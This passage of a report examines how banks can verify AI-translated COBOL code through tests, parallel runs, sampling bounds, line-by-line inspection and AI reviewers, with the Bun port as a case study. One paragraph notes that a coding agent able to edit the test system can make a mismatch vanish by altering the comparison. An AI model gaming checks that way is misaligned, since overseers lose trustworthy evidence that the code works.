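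There is much less evidence about the Java tests. The paper lists results for ten COBOL paragraphs, whose translations passed 30 of 32 tests. Both failures came from a faulty loop in one translation. The COBOL loop ran until a field contained "Y", but the Java loop ran only while the field contained "N", so a blank field would stop only the Java loop. Symbolic execution found the fault because it tried a value that was neither "Y" nor "N", which a person writing tests might not have considered.

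A passed test may also check very little. For one COBOL paragraph, the tool identified 42 program outputs and 34 values going to outside systems, but the Java tests made only seven checks, none on the outgoing values. One reason is that a COBOL variable can become a temporary variable inside a Java function, where a test can't read it. Some error paths are also impossible to reproduce, because COBOL distinguishes database errors by number while the translated Java receives one general error.

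Validating four GenApp programs took 20 to 55 minutes by hand and 8 to 10 minutes with the tool. Hans and colleagues didn't report how many known faults the tests could catch, so their results can't be compared with the 47.6% from American Express. Testing paragraphs one at a time also misses faults between them, such as a job that writes a file in a format the next job can't read.

A later IBM paper, *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation LLMs Augmented with Program Analysis*, covers 20 GenApp programs and ten customers' applications. An AI model judged the translations, so the paper adds little evidence about whether the Java behaves like the COBOL.

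*SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside IBM, compared tests generated by symbolic execution with tests written by AI models. Four models translated 319 short COBOL programs into C. The models' tests covered about 52% of branches, compared with 47% for symbolic execution. But the tests from symbolic execution exposed more faults that the other tests missed, because they included odd inputs such as unprintable characters.

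Entin and colleagues also gave the failed tests back to the models for repairs. The repaired programs gave the right output for 59–66% of a separate set of inputs when the tests came from symbolic execution, and for 49–55% when the models wrote the tests. No program passed all 500 of its final tests, many of which used deliberately damaged input. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably translate better. The comparison still shows that two sets of tests can run similar amounts of code but find different faults.

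### Running both systems in production

In a parallel run, the old system keeps serving customers while the new one receives a copy of the live work. The bank compares their results, often for weeks, and switches over once it is satisfied. Unlike the other methods, a parallel run tests the whole system with real volumes, real dates and the full sequence of overnight jobs.

Some differences in a parallel run are harmless. Suppose an account contains $100 and two withdrawals of $80 arrive at almost the same moment. The old system might accept the first and refuse the second, while the new system does the opposite. Both outcomes are correct, but someone has to investigate the difference. A real error can also cause further differences later. If the new system pays one cent too much interest today, its balance will still be wrong tomorrow, so the bank has to correct the new system's data before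 it can trust the next comparison.

Only one system can pay out the money, so the bank has to block the new system's outgoing payments. The new system's connection to the payment network therefore gets little or no realistic use until the switch. Customers and staff aren't using the new screens yet either. A bank can limit the damage from remaining faults by moving customers in small groups. The British bank TSB instead moved most of its customers in one weekend in 2018.

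A parallel run also covers only the dates it runs, so one from March to May includes three month-ends but no year-end.

### What a million clean replays can prove

Suppose the new program gives a wrong result for a fraction p of all transactions. The chance that one randomly chosen transaction agrees is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them all agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this chance to 5%:

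(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a completely clean sample would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

After one million clean replays, the bound is 3 failures per million. A bank with 50 million transactions a day could still get up to 150 of them wrong every day. To lower the bound to one a day, it would need 150 million clean transactions, or three days of traffic. If the bank fixes a fault in the program, the count should start again because, as Ferenczi and colleagues point out, a test that passed before a repair may fail after it.

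The calculation counts only failures that the comparison can detect. It also assumes that the replays are a random sample of the work the program will do. The 849 American Express tests were not a random sample, because the agents designed them to reach particular branches. The formula gives a bound of 0.35% for 849 tests, but that bound does not apply to real transactions.

A large sample of real transactions can be unrepresentative too. Suppose the new program handles every transaction on 29 February wrongly and all others correctly. Over four years, this is one day in 1,461, or about 684 failures per million transactions. A million replays from October would all match the old program's output and give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 per million, less than a hundredth of the true rate. Ten million would lower the bound further and still miss the error. An October sample would also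 miss errors in year-end calculations.

Even a random sample can miss rare products. If one transaction in 10 million involves an old type of mortgage, a sample of a million has a 90% chance of containing none. At 50 million transactions a day, the bank would still process about five of them daily, and the rewritten program could get all five wrong.

The bank can reduce this risk by testing such cases separately. It can set the date on both test systems to 29 February or 31 December and replay ordinary work. It can also collect old transactions for each product. If 300 representative cases of one product all agree, the bound for that product is 1%, however rare the product is. But someone has to know that the product exists, and the only trace of it may be a branch in the old code. Symbolic execution can help because it finds branches even if no customer has used them.

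### When one model writes both the program and its tests

Tests are less useful if they repeat the program's mistake. Suppose a model treats "more than five days overdrawn" as "five days or more". It writes a program that charges a fee on day five, then a test that requires that fee. The test passes even though both the program and the test are wrong.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in Python. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to exercises that already had trusted tests. The researchers kept solutions that gave some wrong answers but passed at least half of the trusted tests, so the faults were fairly hard to find. The models' own tests detected 14% of the faults when written after the faulty code and 25% when written before any code. The effect remained when the models reasoned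 step by step.

Writing the tests first therefore helps, but these tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Another study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), gave models a written description of the correct behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, but the resulting tests detected at most about 30% of the faults. Since the inputs triggered the faults, the models must often have written the wrong expected output.

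A migration avoids this problem if the expected outputs come from running the old program. The fee test would then use the COBOL program's answer for day five, even if the model's Java gives a different one. But if the model also chooses the inputs, the tests can still miss cases it left out of the Java. If it omitted the rule for 29 February, it will probably not test that date either. Inputs from recorded transactions and symbolic execution of the COBOL don't depend on how the model interpreted the rules.

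Using a different model to write the tests helps less than it might seem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs that AI agents had written separately from one specification, and counted 429 cases in which programs failed together, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared faults came from a few weak points in the specification. The experiment covered programs, not tests, but a model writing tests can misread an unclear rule in the same way as a model writing the program. In a well-known 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written by separate human programmers also often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to ambiguous specifications and similar habits of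 design and reasoning.

Circular checking can occur without an AI model. Blain's tool translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules and then tries to prove that the two match. The translation and the proof rely on the same component to read the COBOL, so the proof can succeed even if that component misreads a statement. In August 2026, Blain used GnuCOBOL to run the original COBOL for 49 programs, written by other people, that the tool had "proved" equivalent. In 24 of them, at least one variable had a different value, mainly because the proofs treated numbers as having unlimited digits, whereas COBOL cuts them to fit their fields. Blain has since changed the tool but has not repeated the check.

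A coding agent that can edit the test system creates another risk, because it can remove a disagreement by changing the comparison instead of the program. Sometimes the test system is at fault. In the October trial by Ferenczi and colleagues, eight of the 69 lasting repairs were to the COBOL test copy, the imitated outside systems or the software that recorded the results. One of the researchers reviewed these repairs and accepted them only after the COBOL program had passed its repeatability check again on every test.

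## How many errors do people catch by reading code line by line?

In a 2026 experiment, people found and fixed 39% of the silent errors in short Python programs written by an AI agent. In 1975, a trained team inspecting a human-written COBOL program found 82% of its known errors. No published experiment appears to measure how many errors people find in AI-written COBOL.

Reading code matters most when a bank changes a rule, because testers can't check the new rule against the old program's output. Someone has to compare the code with what the bank asked for.

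### Reading one change

Suppose a bank introduces a new overdraft fee. Customers who have been overdrawn for more than five days will pay 2% of the amount overdrawn, rounded to the nearest cent, up to a maximum of $40. Student accounts will pay nothing. A model writes this code, which runs once for each customer:

```cobol
01  FEE     PIC 9(2)V99.

*> Charge 2%, with a maximum of $40
IF DAYS-OVERDRAWN > 5
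    COMPUTE FEE = AMOUNT-OVERDRAWN * 0.02
    IF FEE > 40.00
        MOVE 40.00 TO FEE
    END-IF
END-IF
SUBTRACT FEE FROM BALANCE
```

The code compiles and looks reasonable, but it has four errors. A careful reviewer could find them like this:

1. **Learn the purpose.** The reviewer reads the bank's request first and lists its rules. The code never checks the type of account, so students will pay the fee.
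2. **Trace the data.** The reviewer follows FEE from its declaration to its last use. Nothing sets it to zero for customers who owe no fee, so it keeps the previous customer's value. If one customer pays $30, the next will also lose $30, even with money in the account.
3. **Check the boundaries.** Five days and six days both work. But FEE has room for only two digits before the decimal point. For an overdraft of $5,500, the program calculates $110.00, stores $10.00 and then finds that this is below the maximum. The customer pays $10 instead of $40.
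4. **Compare with the manual.** The code leaves out ROUNDED, so COMPUTE cuts off the extra digits. An overdraft of $1,234.80 gives $24.696, so the program charges $24.69 instead of $24.70.

Tests could find all four errors if the tester thought to include a student, two customers in a row, a very large overdraft and an amount that needs rounding up. But a tool that creates tests from the code would probably not test a student account, because the code has no branch for students.

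A reviewer can also notice a misread rule, such as a field that counts calendar days when the bank counts only working days, but only if they know how the bank counts days, which the request doesn't include.

### Inspections at IBM and Aetna

The classic evidence on reading code comes from IBM. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a formal inspection by about four people, including the program's designer, its coder and a tester. Everyone first studied the material alone. A trained moderator, preferably from another project, then ran a meeting in which one person, usually the coder, explained the program in their own words while the team looked for errors. They recorded each error and left the repair for later. Sessions lasted no more than two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that.

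The insurance company Aetna used this method on a COBOL program of 4,439 statements in 1975. Fagan reported the following errors:

| Stage | Errors found per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|
| Inspections of the design and code | 38 |
| Programmers' own tests and preparation for the acceptance test | 8 |
| Acceptance test | 0 |
| First six months of use | 0 |

The inspections found 82% of the errors, or 38 of the 46 per 1,000 statements. About half of the errors they found were in the program's logic, and most of those were omissions, like the missing student exemption in the fee example.

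The 82% includes errors that the team found in the design before anyone had written the code, so it is not a detection rate for reading code alone. The total also leaves out errors still unnoticed after six months. In a separate case from systems programming (software such as operating systems), inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

Fagan included a sample list of errors that appears to come from another COBOL program. The program moved the wrong bytes of a date into the year field and ran a paragraph one too few times. The inspectors also noted that the design should allow for a full stop in a surname. A compiler would accept all three errors, and a test would catch the last only if the test data included such a surname.

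The Aetna team prepared at 709 statements an hour and then inspected the code at 539 an hour, so each person spent about 14 hours on this program, not counting the design inspection. IBM recommended a much slower 150 lines an hour for systems code. Inspectors had checklists for COBOL, Fortran and assembler, because Fagan had found that people needed to be taught or prompted to find errors. A question on one sample checklist, whether each IF had an ELSE where it needed one, could lead a reviewer to the uncleared FEE.

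### Cisco's reviews

Thirty years later, Cisco tried a lighter kind of review, in which developers read changes on their own screens and typed comments. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of Cisco's conferencing software. Smart Bear, which sold the review tool, summarised the results in an article for CM Crossroads.

Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, and fewer when they read faster than 400–500 lines an hour. Smart Bear advised developers to review no more than 400 lines at once and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Cisco's average review was 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few very long reviews may have raised the average.

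Unlike the Aetna figures, these don't show what share of defects the reviewers found, because nobody knew how many there were. Large changes may also contain more routine code, with fewer defects per line. And Smart Bear had an interest in showing that its kind of review worked.

A count of defects can also make a review look more useful than it was. Mäntylä and Lassenius's *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* examined nine industrial and 23 student code reviews and found that 75% of the defects didn't affect the software's visible behaviour. Fixing these defects is worthwhile because it makes the code easier to understand and change, but a reviewer of the overdraft program could leave ten comments about names and layout and still miss the $10 fee.

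### Experiments with AI-written code

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know where the errors are. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks the researchers provided in two, and passed those checks but contained a silent error in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

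One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent errors:

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Used only the provided checks | 6 |
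| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it couldn't have revealed the error. People also didn't know when they had missed an error. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

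The 39% is only a rough guide to professional review. Participants could run the code and question the agent, so the experiment didn't test reading alone. The programs were short, which should make errors easier to find, but several participants said they had little reason to check carefully because the stakes were low. The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results.

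The rate also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, which limits how much a second reviewer can help. Suppose half of a program's errors are easy and each reviewer catches 75% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 8%. One reviewer would catch 41.5% on average. If two reviewers work separately, the share that at least one of them catches is:

- Easy errors: 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%
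- Hard errors: 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%

Two reviewers together would catch about 55% of the errors. If every error were equally hard to find and each reviewer still caught 41.5% on average, they would catch 66%.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) put errors into AI-written C programs for 917 students. The students saw the failed tests, so they already knew something was wrong. The experiment therefore shows how well people repair errors, not how often they notice errors when no test fails.

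In *From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study of security in AI-assisted coding, researchers watched 14 developers work with AI. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with security, but only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. As with the missing student exemption, nobody had told the developers to look for these problems.

### What developers say they check

Surveys can't measure a detection rate, because people don't know how many errors they have missed. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh. The researchers work at universities there, and the paper's opening pages name no commercial sponsor. All but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards. Developers who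 read more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, but the survey can't show that careful reading was the reason.

*Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* (Bulda and Degtiarenko, 2026) cites a CloudBees survey of 200 technology leaders. In the survey, 92% expressed confidence in AI-generated code, but 81% had seen it cause more problems in live systems. CloudBees sells tools for releasing software, and Bulda and Degtiarenko work for Exactpro, a software testing company, so both companies could benefit from concern about these problems.

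Records of real reviews don't rely on people's memories. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written changes receive no review.

One company's records are more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared AI-written changes with others by the same developers in the same month. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within seven days of an AI-written change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The researchers couldn't link each fix to the change that caused it, and they followed changes for only two weeks, while an error in a year-end calculation could take months to appear.

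### Automation bias and tidy code

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can develop for a sensible reason, which is that checking an agent's next answer seems less worthwhile when it has been right many times. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked an AI system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job.

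In their experiment, seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but one of 11 when they had completed one correct task since the failure. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

If attention does fade this quickly, better models could make each remaining error harder to find. At the 97.9% success rate that GPT-6.1 Sol achieved in OpenAI's migration test, about one program in 48 would be faulty, so a reviewer might approve dozens of correct programs before reaching a faulty one.

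Tidy code also lacks some useful warning signs. Code that a person wrote in a hurry may have inconsistent names and missing comments, which prompt a reviewer to look more closely. A model usually produces neat code whether or not the logic is right. In the overdraft program, the comment gives the maximum fee as $40. A reviewer who reads the comment and sees 40.00 in the code may move on without checking whether FEE can hold a larger number.

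Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not be enough to prevent this. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled parts, and many said they had reviewed them more thoroughly. However, their eyes moved across the labelled and unlabelled code in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read both in similar detail. The researchers didn't measure how many errors people found or compare tidy code with untidy code, so the effect of neat formatting alone is still uncertain.

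Explanations can help or mislead a reviewer. At Cisco, developers added notes to their own code before about 15% of reviews, and reviewers found very few defects in those changes. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the developers had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, not that the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. When a model writes the notes, no person has to reread the code to write them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may accept detailed, official-looking AI descriptions of a change without checking them.

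An AI-written review can also direct attention to the wrong place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received such reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### Learning a library with AI help

Reviewers need to keep learning because languages, libraries and systems change. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports an experiment on how AI help affects this learning. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme.

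The 52 developers in one study used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. One was a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

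The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was smallest in reading code and largest in finding and explaining errors, perhaps because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. A reviewer needs both skills, to understand what a line does and to notice when it is wrong.

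How people used AI seemed to matter. Seven developers who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, while four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more motivated learners may simply have asked better questions.

Other experiments found conflicting overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked for explanations, which fits the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's developers. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI help worsened later work done without it, mainly for those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

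Long-term evidence is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. The researchers inferred AI use from practice records, so they couldn't show that AI caused the slower improvement.

None of these studies followed experienced reviewers to see whether they lost skills they already had. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work takes away the practice people need when they have to step in. A COBOL programmer who now only approves a model's code may lose skills in the same way. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

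### Reviewers who barely know the language

Without an experiment on AI-written COBOL, the closest evidence on inexperienced reviewers comes from Python. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their own skill:

| Python skill | People | Silent errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Less experienced people fixed fewer errors but weren't correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The beginners' result comes from only about a dozen attempts, so their true rate could be much higher or lower. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) also found that beginners struggled to understand AI-generated code.

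Unlike a Python beginner, an experienced Java programmer reviewing COBOL knows how to trace data and test boundaries, but may apply Java's rules to the code. In the overdraft program, this reviewer could find the missing student exemption by comparing the code with the request. The other three errors are harder to find. The reviewer might expect a new fee variable for each customer, wouldn't expect a number to lose its first digit at $100, and might overlook the missing ROUNDED, as in the earlier interest example.

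General experience may not make up for this. In the Bangladeshi study, Latif and colleagues found that developers understood AI-generated code better when they had written part of it or when it followed their team's conventions, but that seniority made little difference. The three COBOL developers who ranked COBOL-Coder's programs knew the language but didn't search for planted errors, so their rankings don't give a detection rate either.

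A bank could have two people read each change: one who knows COBOL and one who knows the business rule. It could also give them a checklist, as IBM did in the 1970s, with questions such as "Can this result have more digits than its field?" and "Does this field still hold the last customer's value?" A newcomer can ask these questions without knowing why they matter, but needs to know some COBOL to answer them.

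The bank could then measure how well this works the way American Express measured its tests. It would plant known errors in copies of its own COBOL programs, mix those copies with correct programs and count how many of the errors its reviewers find. Most of the programs would need to be correct, as they are in normal work, or the reviewers would be more suspicious than usual.

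## Can AI reviewers, tests or proofs replace a human reading of every line?

In May 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,000 lines, which a person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 1,780 hours, or 45 working weeks, to read. The port started an argument about how much AI-written code people need to read.

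### Three views of what people should read

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and supervised the port, relied mainly on tests. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun already had a large set of tests that worked whatever language it was written in. When agents kept making the same mistake, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand, so the fix applied everywhere. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, the model he used. His colleague Boris Cherny, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. He lists only automated safeguards, including tests, AI reviews and fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs.

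Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objects to releasing so much unreviewed code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) points out that the Zig version had many bugs that Bun's tests were supposed to catch. If the tests missed those bugs, they can miss new ones in Rust. The programmer Liu (2026) adds that tests check known behaviour on known paths, and that no person had read all the new code. Their arguments support having people read every line of critical code, though neither sets a rule for banks.

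A third view is that people should read only the specification, which states what a program should do, and the riskiest parts of the code. A specification can be much shorter than the program, and a banking expert may be able to check it without knowing COBOL. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reports on an industry meeting whose rules prevented Fowler from naming the speakers. One speaker suggested that a model should interview an expert about a long specification, with questions such as whether a customer who has been overdrawn for exactly five days pays a fee. *Fragments* also quotes the developers of Structured-Prompt-Driven Development, a method in which people review a written specification. The developers may later hand more of this review to AI agents, but want people to keep doing some of it because reviewers learn from it.

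### How the agents ported Bun

Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, which went like this:

1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours deciding how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the decisions down as a guide, which Sumner read.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest. For each change, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for errors. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
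4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compile errors.
5. Agents ran Bun's tests and repaired the code until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows.

The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

On one version of Linux, Bun's 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of them. Fowler (2026) warns in *Recent Changes* that automated testing becomes less trustworthy when AI agents write both the program and its tests. Most of Bun's tests existed before the port, which reduced this problem.

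Sumner read the guide, checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions, and compared "a lot of the code" with the original himself. He doesn't say what share of the code he compared, but it must have been small. The port added just over a million lines. If he had read 300 lines an hour for all 264 hours of those 11 days, he would have covered about 8% of the added lines.

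### What broke in Bun

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are faults in features that used to work. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Here is a simplified example:

```rust
debug_assert!(add_file(path) == expected);
```

This `debug_assert!` line adds a file to a list and checks the result. The equivalent line in Zig ran in every version of the program, but Rust removes the whole line from the version that users receive, so that version doesn't add the file. The developers' test version still worked. A reviewer would need to know this difference between Zig and Rust to see the mistake, as with the difference in rounding between COBOL and Java.

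Another regression was easier to see. An agent had used 64 where the original program used 2,048, and a comment next to the number marked it as temporary. The change lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests evidently didn't use enough file names to reveal the problem, but a person reading that line would have had a good chance of noticing it.

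The first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August, according to the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (2026). Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for at least 12 regressions in that version. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less had been timing out too early. The notes don't identify which regressions came from the port, and version 1.4 also added many new features.

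The port also had clear benefits. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. Prisma, a database company, had trouble with memory leaks and lost connections in the Zig version, and found the Rust version handled the same situations well. But Kelley was right that passing the tests didn't rule out new faults. Most Bun users who hit a regression have to report a bug and wait for an update, but a bank may also have to correct customers' accounts.

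### How much reading would cost

Reading Bun's original 535,000 lines would take 1,780 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $178,000, only slightly more than the AI use cost. Ten people could finish in about four and a half weeks. A bank could afford this for a critical system if it could find ten people who knew the language.

More careful reading would take much longer. At the 150 lines an hour that IBM recommended for systems code, four-person inspection meetings alone would take about 14,300 person-hours, eight times as many as the less careful reading. Reviewers of a port also have to read the new code beside the old code, and they would still miss some errors.

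Reading only the riskiest code takes much less time than reading every line. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, except in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer must prevent them. An AI-generated report, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), counted 13,365 uses of unsafe code a week after the port. By July, the unsafe sections contained about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. One person could read the unsafe sections in 90 hours, compared with 2,600 hours for all the Rust code.

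However, Sumner describes four of the 19 regressions in detail, and none of them appears to involve unsafe code. Someone who read only those 27,000 lines would probably have missed all four. A bank would have the same problem if it reviewed only the code that calculates interest, because an error in the code that sorts account numbers can send a payment to the wrong account.

### A COBOL compiler and a bank's tests

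Fowler also heard about a group that had used AI to write a copy of the GnuCOBOL compiler in Rust. The copy had 70,000 lines and took three days to produce. Reading it at 300 lines an hour would take nearly six 40-hour weeks. Fowler describes the project only briefly and doesn't name the model or say what the group tested, what anyone read or what broke, so this is much weaker evidence than the Bun port.

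A compiler is also easier to test than most bank software. The group could compile any COBOL program with both the original and the copy, then compare the results. Fowler notes that an existing program lets developers build new tests this way, though he didn't know how good GnuCOBOL's own tests were. Such testing matters because a fault in a compiler can affect every program compiled with it.

In another port, a developer quoted by Willison used AI to translate part of a JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust. The developer chose what to port and in what order, and gave the agents hundreds of small instructions. Porting the 25,000 lines took two weeks. The new version had to produce exactly the same output as the old one, and the developer reported no regressions. The project could also use test262, a public collection of JavaScript tests, but there is no similar public collection for something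 like one bank's mortgage rules.

No published study appears to measure how good banks' tests are. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks repeating the Bun port would require "an extremely robust test suite" and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Many banks no longer have such an engineer for their oldest systems.

The tests in the American Express trial caught fewer than half of the planted faults. The trial had about 25 tests per 1,000 lines of COBOL, while Bun had about 113 per 1,000 lines of Zig, though this comparison is rough. Sumner doesn't report a similar experiment with planted faults, so the higher ratio doesn't show how many faults Bun's tests would catch.

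Microsoft (2025) also found tests crucial when its agents worked on COBOL. The agents could handle only chains of program calls up to three levels deep. Newer models can probably manage more, but a bank still has to test the whole chain.

### When code passes its tests but people reject it

Code can pass its tests and still be unfit for release. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

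Reviewers don't always agree about what good code is, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR used that figure as the maximum realistic score. For example, if they accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. After this adjustment, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

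Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. In other cases, the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, although it had passed. The changes were also small, with the human-written solutions to these problems changing about 17 lines on average.

The study shows that experienced people can find problems in AI-written code even when the test score is high. It doesn't show that half of today's AI-written code is faulty. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human developer would normally have, and newer models may write better code. The reviewers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks.

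Tests sometimes reject correct code too. OpenAI warns that this can happen with tests from real projects, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. It seemed to be rare in METR's sample. When the maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found a valid change for only one problem.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can read a million lines without getting tired, but they often miss defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026) tested them on code changes with known defects, and the best systems found about a third of them. The study concludes that AI should help human reviewers, not decide alone whether code goes into a product.

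An AI reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most defects. In the same study, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A bank that judged the tool by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches. Two of the three reviewing systems in the study couldn't run the code, so a coding agent that can run tests might do better.

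*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, March 2026) compared eight models with human reviewers on 350 code changes. The models found 15–31% of the problems the human reviewers had pointed out. They did best when they saw only the changed lines, and worse when they also received the rest of the file or information about the surrounding project. This could be a serious weakness in COBOL, where a reviewer may need the declaration at the top of a file to see that a number won't fit in its field.

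AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often. Each false alarm takes time to investigate, and people may stop reading the warnings carefully if most of them are wrong.

There appear to be no published results for AI reviewers of COBOL, Fortran or mainframe assembler. The 2,269 review tasks in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), for instance, are all in Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript or C#. The closest result is for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips that has much less public code than Python. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which 12 models judged correct and faulty versions of Verilog designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and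 59% of the correct ones.

These detection rates are much higher than those in the other studies, probably because the task was different. The Verilog models only had to decide whether a design was correct, whereas the others had to find particular problems in a change to a larger project. A model can also reach a high detection rate by rejecting nearly everything.

The false alarm rate would make a large difference to a bank. Take the earlier example of 10,000 migrated COBOL programs, 210 of them faulty, and suppose an AI reviewer misses 3.5% of the faulty ones:

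| False alarm rate | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Programs left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 203 | 196 | 399 |
| 59% | 203 | 5,776 | 5,979 |

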